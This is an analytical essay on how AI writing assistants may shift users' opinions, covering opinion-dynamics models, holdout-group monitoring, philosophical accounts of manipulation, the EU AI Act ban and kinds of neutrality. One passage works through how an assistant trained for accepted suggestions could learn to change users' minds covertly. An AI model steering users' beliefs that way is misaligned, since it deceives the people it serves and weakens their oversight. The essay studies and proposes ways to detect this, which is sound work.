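Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled what happens when AI edits the posts that people on a social network read. They adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which everyone has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour) and revises it in rounds:

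new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in neighbours' posts.

The weight λ measures a person's stubbornness. At λ = 1 they ignore everyone else, and at λ = 0 their initial opinion has no further influence. Their neighbours are the people whose posts they read, some of whom may influence them more than others.

When an author with current opinion x writes a post with AI, readers see mx + (1 − m)ν instead of the x they would see without it, where m is the weight on the author's opinion and ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. If m = 0.9 and ν = 0.6, an author at 0.4 appears to be at 0.42, and an author at 0.8 appears to be at 0.78.

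The formula for the average opinion requires some strong conditions. AI edits every post, everyone is equally stubborn, and everyone has the same total influence on others. Under the last condition, the average post that people read equals the average post that people write, so the calculation needs only averages. Let A₀ be the average initial opinion and A the average once it has stopped changing. Then

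A = λA₀ + (1 − λ)[mA + (1 − m)ν].

Subtracting A₀ from both sides and collecting the terms gives

A − A₀ = [(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))] × (1 − m)(ν − A₀).

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − A₀), is the one-off bias, which is the average change AI makes when it edits everyone's initial opinion once. The fraction in square brackets is the amplification factor. Without AI the average would have stayed at A₀, so the editing causes the whole difference.

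With λ = 0.3, m = 0.9, a neutral point of 0.6 and an initial average of 0.4, the one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The amplification factor is 0.7 ÷ (0.3 + 0.07), or about 1.89, so the average eventually rises by about 0.038, to 0.438. It reaches 0.414 after one round and 0.423 after two. The bias accumulates because edited posts shift people's opinions, people write their next posts from those shifted opinions, and AI edits the new posts too.

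The factor exceeds 1, and so amplifies the bias, only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. At m = 0.9, that means a stubbornness λ below about 0.47. At λ = 0.6, the same one-off bias of 0.02 produces a smaller shift of 0.0125. The average also can't move past the AI's neutral point, so the shift in this example could never exceed 0.2.

Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions in simulations on part of Twitter's real network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections. They estimated how AI changes the opinion in a post by comparing the scores of real posts before and after Gemma 3 12B edited them. In some simulations about abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

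That figure depends on several choices in the simulation. Sixty percent of users had AI edit every post they wrote, for 100 rounds. The shift grew as users became less stubborn, and was largest when the population was almost evenly split and AI favoured the smaller side. In the simple formula, with m = 0.9, a factor of 8.9 requires a stubbornness of about 0.012, meaning that people give their initial opinion hardly any weight. The simulation isn't strictly comparable to the formula, though, because its AI changed opinions in a more complicated way. The 8.9 is also a ratio, so if the one-off bias were 0.002, the final shift would be less than 0.02.

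The model also assumes that readers take posts at face value, but some may discount writing that looks like AI. On the other hand, it leaves out any effect on the writer, which was the subject of the slanted-assistant experiments. Earlier research has tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model on people, but nobody has tested this version or knows what λ would be for a real dispute over abortion. The formula is more useful for showing what drift would depend on than for predicting its size.

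### When people can choose their company

In that model, people never change whom they listen to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants could switch between small chat groups. The 711 American participants discussed a divisive topic in 80 online sessions, each with four three-minute rounds. Some had an AI that suggested messages based on their own position, while others had one that also took the other group members' views into account.

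Segregation, the tendency of people with similar opinions to end up together, hardly changed with the first kind of AI but fell with the second. Although many participants used few or none of the suggestions, conversations became more positive, which seems to have helped mixed groups stay together. In a follow-up experiment, instructing people to communicate in this way had no detectable effect on segregation.

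Opinion can drift even if segregation falls. Under the conditions of the amplification formula, the final average doesn't depend on who reads whom. An assistant could therefore bring opposing camps into the same conversation and still move their average opinion toward its own neutral point. Huq and colleagues studied who talked to whom, so their results are not evidence of such a shift.

### A monitoring scheme

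Detecting real drift would require measuring both the assistant's slant and people's attitudes, repeatedly and in the same way. The slant is easier to measure, because testers could give each new model the same set of inputs and compare its outputs with those of earlier models.

*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for measuring drift. A model writes an argument from a given position on one of 112 debate propositions, then a second copy of the model reads the argument and identifies its position on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". None of the nine models preserved the position more than 70% of the time on default settings. GPT-5.4 preserved it 59% of the time, less than the older GPT-4.1 at 69%, so a newer model isn't always more faithful. GPT-5.4 preserved strong agreement almost every time but mild agreement only 15% of the time.

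Testers would need to adapt this method. A preservation rate doesn't show which way positions move, so testers should also report directional bias. The same readers, human or software, should judge every release, because a change in readers could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the assistant. Testers should use the finished product with its hidden instructions, since a single guideline from X was enough to slant Grok's explanations. Keeping some inputs secret would make it harder for a company to tune its model to the test.

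To measure changes in attitudes, the company could withhold suggestions from a randomly chosen holdout group, then survey that group and the other users before the assistant's launch and every few months afterwards. The survey should include topics on which the test inputs revealed no slant. If the groups diverge on those as well, something other than the slant is probably responsible. Large experiments of this kind are feasible. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes one at ICLR 2025 in which more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews, half of the total, received AI feedback.

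Holdout groups have two weaknesses. First, people in them may use AI anyway. In a survey after the ICML experiment, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those whose policy allowed it. Second, people in the holdout group still read what everyone else writes. In the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, AI influences readers, not writers, so both groups could drift together and show no difference. To detect that drift, the company would have to switch suggestions on for whole workplaces, schools or regions at a time, so that people in the holdout group mostly read one another.

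Comparing users of different assistants would also help, provided that they don't choose their own. A large employer could randomly assign different products to its departments and see whether opinions diverge in the direction predicted from the test inputs. But if all the products lean the same way, as the audits suggest they often do, the employer could detect the effect only by including a group that gets no suggestions.

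### How many people it would take

Suppose the assistant shifts attitudes by 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the field experiment's estimate of 0.034. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.03, n is 15.68 ÷ 0.0009, or about 17,400, so the two groups together need almost 35,000 people. Because d is squared, a shift half as large would take four times as many.

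Adjusting for people's earlier answers, as in the autocomplete experiments, reduces the number of participants needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between earlier and later answers. Asking several questions on the same issue usually gives a higher r than asking one. Practical problems raise the number again.

| Design | People per group |
|---|---|
| One survey, no earlier answers | 17,400 |
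| Earlier answers with r = 0.7 | 8,900 |
| Earlier answers with r = 0.9 | 3,300 |
| r = 0.9, with AI use as in the ICML survey | 7,000 |
| The same, assigned by workplace | 13,800 |

In the fourth row, AI use differs between the groups by only 69 percentage points (91.5 minus 22.5), which shrinks the visible shift from 0.03 to about 0.021. The last row is for workplaces of 50 people whose members resemble one another slightly (a correlation of 0.02), which nearly doubles the required sample. Even with good earlier measurements, the scheme needs close to 28,000 people in total. If one in twenty replied to an invitation, the company would have to invite about 550,000.

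A larger sample doesn't remove the bias caused by people dropping out. Suppose 5% of the holdout group stop answering because they miss the suggestions, and their opinions differ from everyone else's by 0.6 standard deviations. The group's average then moves by 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 standard deviations, as much as the effect the researchers are trying to detect. They would have to follow up with people who drop out, including those who stop using the product.

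### Privacy and access to data

A scheme like this links people's political opinions to their use of a product that their employer may be paying for. The main comparison needs only survey answers and a record of who had suggestions, so nobody has to read what people write. An outside body could run the surveys and use a random code to match each person's answers over time, while the company kept the names and never saw individual answers. To measure how often people write about an issue, software on their devices could count topics and send only the totals.

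Outsiders also need the company's cooperation, and the law gives them limited help. Tsirtsis and colleagues point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users to assess "systemic risks", undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These risks include harm to civic discourse and elections, so a researcher could argue that drift is one of them. But an assistant inside a word processor may not count as a platform. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing, but Tsirtsis and colleagues consider it unclear whether developers must check if a model nudges the opinions in people's texts.

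To create a holdout group, somebody has to turn the suggestions off for randomly chosen people, so even full access to a company's records is not enough. The company can turn them off, and so can a government department or university that controls its staff's software settings.

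## When influence becomes manipulation

A company that tested its writing assistant against a holdout group might find that the suggestions shifted users' opinions by 0.03 standard deviations. The size of the shift wouldn't show whether the company had manipulated anyone, because a good newspaper might shift its readers' opinions by more. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Flattery, guilt trips and clever framing fit neither description, and philosophers disagree about which of them are manipulative and why.

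### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. The argument starts from the experience of people who learn that someone has manipulated them. They feel played because they had misunderstood their own motives. By contrast, a buyer who knows that a salesperson earns commission can allow for that when weighing the advice.

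The definition fits the hidden instructions in the 2023 experiment on social media. Few writers noticed the slant, and even a suspicious writer could not easily have found out that it was deliberate.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects that people often manipulate each other openly. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, knowing that guilt will keep her at home. She can see exactly what he is doing. In another example, a woman approaching 30 sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why marketers have targeted her, but she still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

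Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases someone has tried to hide an influence and failed. But the father hides nothing. Defenders of the definition could call his behaviour pressure rather than manipulation, so the example will mainly persuade people who already consider guilt trips manipulative.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether it occurred would depend on how alert the victim was. A car salesperson who plays on a buyer's pride would no longer be manipulating once the buyer saw through it, even though the salesperson had done nothing differently. Susser and colleagues can answer much of this objection because they distinguish attempted from successful manipulation. On their view, the same hidden instruction could manipulate one writer and be a failed attempt on another who noticed it, and we can blame the operator for both.

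AI researchers have adopted versions of this definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, and measures its effect by changes in belief. Such changes can show that an influence worked, but an honest argument could also produce them.

### Influence that bypasses reason

On another view, manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) shows why this view is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, the view covers a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking, but not flattery or guilt trips, which leave people able to deliberate. If it is broadened to cover every influence that isn't rational, it also includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

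Between these extremes, Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, defines an influence as manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Sunstein objects to such influence because it fails to respect people's autonomy and may lead them to make choices that serve the manipulator instead of themselves. The word "sufficiently" makes the definition hard to apply, since we would first need to know how much deliberation each kind of choice deserves. Barnhill (2016) also questions the definition, partly because people manipulate some responses that nobody ought to deliberate about.

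Writing assistants don't clearly bypass reason. The people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* reasoned when they judged suggestions, but about points the assistant had selected. An account of manipulation by the philosopher Massimo Renzo, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits this better. Renzo holds that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason by intentionally interfering with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. A writer could correctly judge ten arguments for one side and still misjudge the issue because the assistant never produced an argument against that side.

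The philosopher Neil Levy argues, in reply to critics of nudging, that a nudge can itself give people a reason. For example, a surgeon might say that 90% of patients survive an operation instead of saying that 10% die. If surgeons tend to choose the first wording when they favour operating, the wording is evidence of what the surgeon thinks, and a patient can reasonably respond to it. The studies of defaults by McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein partly support this, because participants inferred from a default what the policymaker wanted people to do. A suggested sentence can give a reason even more directly, by stating an argument.

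This reply defends some writing assistants better than others. The surgeon's wording is a good reason only if it reflects an honest medical opinion. Similarly, a writer may take a suggestion as evidence of what people usually say about a subject. If the operator has secretly told the model to favour one side, that evidence is misleading, and the slant works because the writer responds reasonably to it.

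### Leading people astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

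This explains how people can manipulate without lying. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago draws attention to misleading evidence, such as a misplaced handkerchief, until Othello believes that his wife has been unfaithful. It also explains why the same technique can be innocent. Describing a famine vividly so that someone feels as sad as it warrants is not manipulation, because it moves the emotion toward the ideal.

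The ideal that counts is the one the influencer believes in. Noggle compares this with lying, since people who say something false but believe it are mistaken, not lying. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is therefore not a manipulator on this account, though Noggle condemns the behaviour on other grounds. The philosopher Gillian Brock suggested a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion as a counterexample. Noggle accepted that such an advertiser does not manipulate, but doubted that many exist.

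Many readers will find that too generous, but it excuses fewer operators than it might seem to. An operator that sincerely thinks social media is good for society could give an assistant hidden instructions to argue for it. But if the operator also wants writers to think the suggestions are neutral, it is trying to give them a false belief about the assistant. And if it knows of serious objections and tells the assistant to leave them out, it resembles the charity in one of Noggle's examples, which doesn't mention how much of each donation goes on salaries and other overheads.

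Nagging and peer pressure are harder for this account to explain, because they need not cause a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's newer "Mistake Account" (2025) defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can include giving in against one's better judgement. Critics question whether pressure always works that way. A tired writer who accepts a sentence they doubt, just to finish, would be a similar case.

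### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose their method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. One test is whether a persuader would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. The marketers of baby products probably would have, but a doctor who explains the risks of smoking so that a patient understands them would not.

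Klenk first called this "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk switched to "indifference", because "careless" suggested lazy people and many manipulators plan thoroughly.

The obvious objection is that the definition covers too much. A parent who sings a toddler to sleep is indifferent to whether the song reveals reasons to sleep, and many sellers are indifferent to whether their methods reveal reasons to buy. Klenk accepts that such cases count as manipulation and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This keeps the definition consistent but weakens the accusation, because a critic who shows that a company manipulated its users must still explain why that was wrong.

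The definition is useful for writing assistants because it focuses on how developers choose suggestions. A developer that tests several styles and keeps the one people accept most often has chosen that style for its acceptance rate, not because it helps people see reasons. The developer would have kept a style that gave no reasons if people had accepted it more often.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

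If a slant comes from the training text, perhaps nobody meant to influence anyone. Noggle and Susser et al. both require an intention to influence, so on their accounts a slant that nobody intended isn't manipulation. Noggle's reason is that the definition should let people tell when they are manipulating someone, since a rule against manipulation would otherwise be pointless.

Other philosophers require less for influence to count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marcia Baron's view that wanting someone to do something and being reckless about the means can be enough. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them without consciously meaning to.

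Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask whether a system could itself have something like an intention. They analyse manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that attributing intent to a system is not a claim about its moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

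An example shows how a writing assistant could acquire such an incentive. Suppose developers train an assistant to get as many suggestions accepted as possible, and it writes praise of social media better than it writes criticism. People who dislike social media accept 30% of critical suggestions and 20% of favourable ones. People who like it accept 40% of favourable ones. Suppose also that ten favourable suggestions are enough to turn a critic into a fan. Over *n* suggestions, where *n* is more than ten, the two strategies produce these numbers of acceptances:

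agreeing with the critic: 0.3n

changing the critic's mind: 0.2 × 10 + 0.4(n − 10) = 0.4n − 2

The two are equal at n = 20. In a shorter session, the assistant gets more acceptances by agreeing with the critic, but over 100 suggestions, changing the critic's mind brings 38 acceptances instead of 30. This advantage exists even though no developer in the example wants anyone to like social media. The figures are invented, and real opinions don't change so easily, but they illustrate a point that Carroll and colleagues make about recommendation systems: a system that optimises over a longer period has more opportunity to benefit from changing its users.

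An incentive doesn't prove that the system acts on it. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking at whether a system adapts its behaviour in ways that maintain or increase its influence. A researcher could train two copies of an assistant, one on simulated writers who are won over by favourable suggestions and the other on simulated writers who are put off by them. If the assistant had inherited its slant from the training text, both copies should keep it. If it had learned to change writers' minds so that they would accept more suggestions, the second copy should stop making favourable suggestions, because they would no longer have that effect.

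Klenk doubts that most machines can aim to reveal reasons, arguing that they cannot even understand cause and effect. This view is hard to defend for current language models, which can state and assess reasons in detail. But a model can state a good reason without having chosen it because it is good. If training rewards only acceptance, the model's suggestions may include reasons because they lead users to accept the text.

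### Five writing assistants

The table applies the four accounts to five assistants and concerns only their influence on the writer. It assumes that the influence works and that the sponsored suggestion has no label.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason (Sunstein) | Leading astray (Noggle) | Indifference (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator hides a slant on purpose | Yes | Partly | Yes, if it wants writers to think the assistant neutral | Yes, unless it chose the arguments for the reasons they reveal |
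| The slant comes from training data | No | Partly | No | Possibly, if the developer cared only about acceptance |
| A rewrite makes the writer sound surer | No | Only if the writer barely reads it | No, unless the developer intends to mislead | Possibly, for the same reason as above |
| A paying sponsor places a suggestion | Yes | Yes, if it gives no reason | Yes, if it wants writers to think nobody paid | Yes |
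| The user chose an openly partisan assistant | No | Mostly not | Only if the operator thinks its claims false or irrelevant | Possibly |

A hidden instruction and a slant in the training data could produce the same suggestions. Sunstein's definition must then treat the two alike, because it concerns how an influence engages the target's thinking. The other accounts can treat them differently, because they depend partly on what the influencer wanted or cared about. Each approach gets something right, since the writer is no better off if the slant was an accident, but it would be odd to accuse a company of manipulating people with a slant it knew nothing about.

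A company can't claim ignorance, though, once an audit has shown that its assistant softens posts against one side. Leaving the slant in place is then a decision. The company may still not want to change anyone's opinion, so Noggle's account would probably not apply. Baron's idea of recklessness might, because the company wants people to accept its suggestions and knows that the suggestions may also change their opinions.

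When a rewrite makes someone sound surer, it is more likely to mislead readers than the writer, because the writer can compare it with the original and readers see only one text. Readers also trusted AI-assisted writers slightly more in the British study by Röttger and colleagues. On Noggle's account, a writer who knows that the new version overstates their confidence and sends it to win an argument is manipulating readers, because the writer is trying to create a false belief. A writer who hasn't noticed the change is not manipulating anyone on this account, but Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI increases the risk of "unwitting manipulation" by people who mean no harm.

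The accounts of manipulation come closest to agreeing about the sponsored suggestion. Suppose someone is telling a friend about a weekend in Lisbon, and the assistant suggests the name of a hotel whose owner has paid for the mention. The payment determined which hotel appeared, so the suggestion is manipulative on Klenk's account even if the hotel is excellent. A sponsor who sincerely believes the hotel is excellent might not count as manipulative on Noggle's account, unless the sponsor also wants the writer to think the name came up by chance. The friend is misled too, because a paid advert has reached them as a personal recommendation.

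The accounts differ most clearly on the partisan assistant. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who is aware of an influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, not manipulated. Klenk thinks awareness isn't enough to rule out manipulation, and describes a moderate Republican who knows that radicals on Twitter want to provoke her and becomes more resentful anyway. In Klenk's view, a partisan assistant that chose phrases because they anger people would be manipulative even if it did so openly. But whether the assistant wrongs the user depends partly on whether the user chose it. Someone who wants help arguing their party's case has received what they asked for, at least if the slant is the one they agreed to.

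### Unnoticed influence and the power to edit

People are unaware of much of what influences them. Someone may pick up a friend's turn of phrase, or feel more cheerful about politics on a sunny day, without anyone having wronged them. Susser and colleagues say we don't feel constantly manipulated because we can usually reflect on such influences and take them into account. That seems optimistic, since few people could list everything that shaped their view of standardised testing. An influence is not wrong merely because the person is unaware of it, since people influence one another this way all the time.

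Accidental influence is everywhere, but that doesn't make deliberate influence harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. If a man recognises a rival on the way to the same job interview and deliberately bumps the rival out of the door just as it closes, the accidental bumps don't excuse what he did.

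Carroll and colleagues point out another problem with relying on awareness, which is that people can be unaware of different things. A user may not know that a system is operating, how it makes decisions or how its developers trained it. Almost nobody can explain how a language model produces a sentence, so we can't expect users to understand the system completely. It seems more important for a writer to know whether somebody has made the suggestions favour one side, and on whose behalf.

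Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation always reduces autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that a loss of autonomy has to be shown by testing. The slanted-assistant experiments measured changes in opinion, not autonomy. Someone whose view of fracking moved slightly may be as able to reconsider it as before.

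Two other proposals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy work better for writing assistants. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, such as a right not to be deceived. Patricia Greenspan suggests that it is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Users generally expect a writing assistant to help them say what they think. A paid or hidden slant violates that expectation even if each sentence is true and no opinion changes. A slant inherited from training data violates it less clearly, unless the company has promised neutrality or has found the slant and kept quiet. Whether telling users about a slant would be enough depends partly on how disclosure affects them in practice.

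Manipulation normally leaves people free to choose but influences how they choose. So if a company replies that people can reject suggestions or edit the ones they accept, it has a good answer to a charge of coercion but a much weaker one to a charge of manipulation. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't undermine autonomy, because people remain free to choose. Even if she is right, manipulation may be wrong for other reasons.

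Editing also lets writers control their text, but not necessarily their attitudes. A writer can delete a sentence about addiction but can't undo having read it, and even people who accepted no suggestions reportedly changed their opinions. Writers also can't add an argument that never occurred to them because the assistant kept supplying others. In the British study, writers seldom chose to edit.

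The reply works best when a rewrite makes the writer sound more certain. The writer has the original, the change is in the words themselves, and software could mark every "perhaps" it removed. A person who sees those marks and keeps the new version has taken responsibility for it. There is no comparable way to mark a slant spread over thousands of suggestions, because each sentence may be reasonable on its own.

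### The ban in the EU's AI Act

European law has its own definition. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and a company breaks it only if all of the following elements are present. The list follows the summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025):

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
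- The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
- The distortion works by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result is significant harm to them or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the ban. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that these guidelines are not binding.

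Lawyers also disagree about whether manipulation under the EU AI Act requires intent. DLA Piper reads the draft guidelines as saying that no human has to intend to deceive, as long as the system uses manipulative techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that legislators changed the original proposal so that a distorting effect can be enough, even without intent. But Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says that for purposefully manipulative techniques, the provider or user of the system must intend to cause significant harm.

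That last reading is hard to reconcile with the phrase "the objective, or the effect", which would have little purpose if a company always had to intend the harm. Still, the word "purposefully" must exclude something. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which predates the final text, proposes applying the word to the system's own behaviour. A system would qualify if it manipulated systematically to bring about an outcome, but not if it did so by chance. On that reading, an assistant that had learned to change minds to get its suggestions accepted could be covered. One that had only absorbed a slant from its training text probably would not be, because it isn't using the slant to achieve anything.

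A hidden slant like the one in the 2023 experiment would meet some of the elements. Writers can read the suggestions, so they aren't subliminal in the usual sense, but concealing an instruction to argue for one side could well count as manipulative or deceptive. The "behaviour" and "decision" elements are harder to meet. Publishing a post is both a behaviour and a decision, while an attitude is neither, so the change in what people write fits these elements better than the change in what they believe.

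A changed attitude could still change a decision, such as a vote. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split and attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would raise support from 50% to about 58%. The field experiment's shift of 0.034 would raise it to about 51.4%. Nobody could say which voters had changed sides, so a regulator would have to argue from the group's average, which the reference to a "group" seems to allow. The regulator would also have to show that the assistant had impaired people's ability to decide and not just given them arguments.

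Significant harm is the hardest element to meet. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines say that a system using subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is unlikely to cause such harm. So a system can bypass people's awareness and still be legal. The guidelines also say that personalised adverts are not inherently manipulative. A sponsored hotel name would probably cause too little harm to fall under the ban, though consumer law might apply. A slightly more favourable view of social media would cause even less harm.

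A shift in attitude alone therefore can't meet the definition, but it could be part of a case that does. Suppose an assistant on a patients' forum has hidden instructions to favour a supplement over a prescribed drug. A patient uses it to write several posts, comes to doubt the drug, stops taking it and is hospitalised. The operator concealed the instruction, the patient made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the harm was serious. If the patient had come to doubt the drug but kept taking it, a regulator would need to find other users who had stopped taking it.

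## Whether a default can be neutral, and who should set it

A well-known argument about defaults suggests that a company can't make its writing assistant neutral, even if it wants to avoid manipulating its users. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, describe the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food influences what people choose. Any order will influence customers, whether the director arranges the food to make them better off, at random, or to make them as obese as possible. Few people would recommend the last two options.

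Thaler and Sunstein call the first option libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because the director steers people for their own good, and libertarian because customers can still take the dessert. An employer with a pension plan similarly needs a rule for employees who never return the form. Setting their contributions at zero looks neutral only because people are used to it. Requiring everyone to choose isn't neutral either, since it produces more savers than an opt-in rule and fewer than automatic enrolment, and it imposes a decision on people who would rather not make one.

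The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018), agree that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they distinguish arrangements that happen to influence people from those designed to do so. They argue that a calculated order "imposes the will of one agent on another", even if a random one would have influenced customers just as much. They compare a law requiring seat belts with an imaginary subliminal television message that makes people brush their teeth. The law restricts people more, but drivers know about it and decide to obey, while the viewers never learn what made them brush.

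Thaler and Sunstein could answer that once a cafeteria director learns how the order of dishes affects what people choose, the director can't forget it, so any order is deliberate. But knowing about an effect is different from choosing an arrangement to produce it. A director who puts hot dishes before cold ones may know that this sells more soup without caring how much soup anyone eats.

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, asks why a cafeteria that puts fruit first seems more acceptable than subliminal images, given that a government could openly announce that it uses either. Bovens answers that a watchful person must be able to recognise each particular use of a method, even if the government has announced that it uses the method. Customers can see that the fruit comes first, but subliminal images flash by too fast to notice. The cafeteria doesn't need a sign explaining the arrangement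 as long as customers could figure it out, and a sign might stop the arrangement from working.

Writers can read every suggestion a writing assistant makes, but they can't see how often it favours one side. By Bovens's test, a slanted assistant is therefore closer to the subliminal image than to the cafeteria. An assistant that rewrites existing text does better on the test, at least if the software marks what it changed.

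Bovens also worries less about nudges that help people do what they already want overall than about nudges that serve other goals. By this standard, supplying an argument for a policy the writer doubts is more worrying than completing a sentence the writer had in mind, even if the policy is a good one.

### A writing assistant can stay silent

A cafeteria has to put some food first, but a writing assistant doesn't have to suggest anything. Thaler and Sunstein's argument that defaults are unavoidable is therefore weaker here, though it still applies to whether the assistant starts on or off. According to Google's *Smart Compose in Gmail now available for G Suite* (2018), the company turned on its sentence-completion tool for all its business users, who could turn it off in their settings. Google had to ship the tool on or off, or ask each user, but none of these options required the tool to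 complete sentences about abortion.

The argument is somewhat stronger when an assistant makes a suggestion, because every sentence has some content and emphasis. It also applies to rewrites, since a person who clicks "improve" has asked for different words. Even then, the software could correct the spelling and leave the person's argument alone.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that taking no position implicitly favours whichever side is already stronger. An assistant that helps with every subject except politics might favour a lobbyist, who already has polished arguments, over a first-time campaigner, who does not. But the campaigner had that disadvantage before the assistant existed. Declining to reduce it may be a fault, though a different one from pushing the campaigner towards a particular view.

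Fisher and colleagues give further reasons to think complete neutrality is impossible. A moderate position is still a position, and the ideal of neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance. Nobody can fully check whether a developer's intentions were neutral, or foresee all the consequences of a design. They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality instead, and they propose eight ways to do so, each with drawbacks. Approximations are useful because a company can reduce a slant without having a perfect standard, but it first has to decide which kind of neutrality to approximate.

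### Five meanings of neutrality

For a writing assistant, "neutral" can mean at least five things:

- **Silence:** it suggests nothing on contested topics.
- **Fidelity:** it keeps the writer's position and degree of certainty.
- **Equal room:** it gives each side the same space.
- **Public opinion:** it favours each side as often as the public does.
- **Evidence:** it makes only claims that good evidence supports.

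Suppose a town is considering a lower speed limit, which 70% of residents support. Studies of similar towns found that injuries fell by a fifth and journeys took about a minute longer. A resident writing to the council types "I'm not convinced we need a lower limit" and pauses. The five meanings call for different suggestions.

| Meaning | What the assistant suggests | Suggestions for the lower limit, out of 100 |
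|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | None |
| Fidelity | "The current one seems to work well enough." | 0 |
| Equal room | Arguments for and against, equally often | 50 |
| Public opinion | Arguments for and against, but more often for | 70 |
| Evidence | "In similar towns, injuries fell by a fifth." | Depends on the claim |

The choice of default also affects what the council reads. Suppose 70 supporters and 30 opponents write letters of equal length, and everyone writes 70% of their sentences alone and accepts the assistant's suggestions for the rest. With fidelity, every sentence matches its writer's view, so 70% of the sentences favour the lower limit.

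If the assistant gives both sides equal room, half of its suggested sentences are favourable. The favourable share is then 70 + 15 = 85% in supporters' letters and 15% in opponents' letters. Across all the letters it is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 15 = 64%, so the council would think the proposal less popular than it is.

If the suggestions match public opinion, the shares are 70 + 21 = 91% for supporters and 21% for opponents. The overall share is 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 21 = 70%, which matches public opinion, but every letter contains sentences its writer disagrees with. Real writers would reject many of those sentences, so the distortion would be smaller, but a company that checked only the overall balance would still miss it.

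### Silence: Google and the pronouns

*Gmail Smart Compose* (2019), Google's technical paper on the tool, describes an early case. When a user typed "I am meeting an investor next week", the model suggested "Did you want to meet him", but when the user was meeting a nurse, it suggested "her". Google chose to withhold every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

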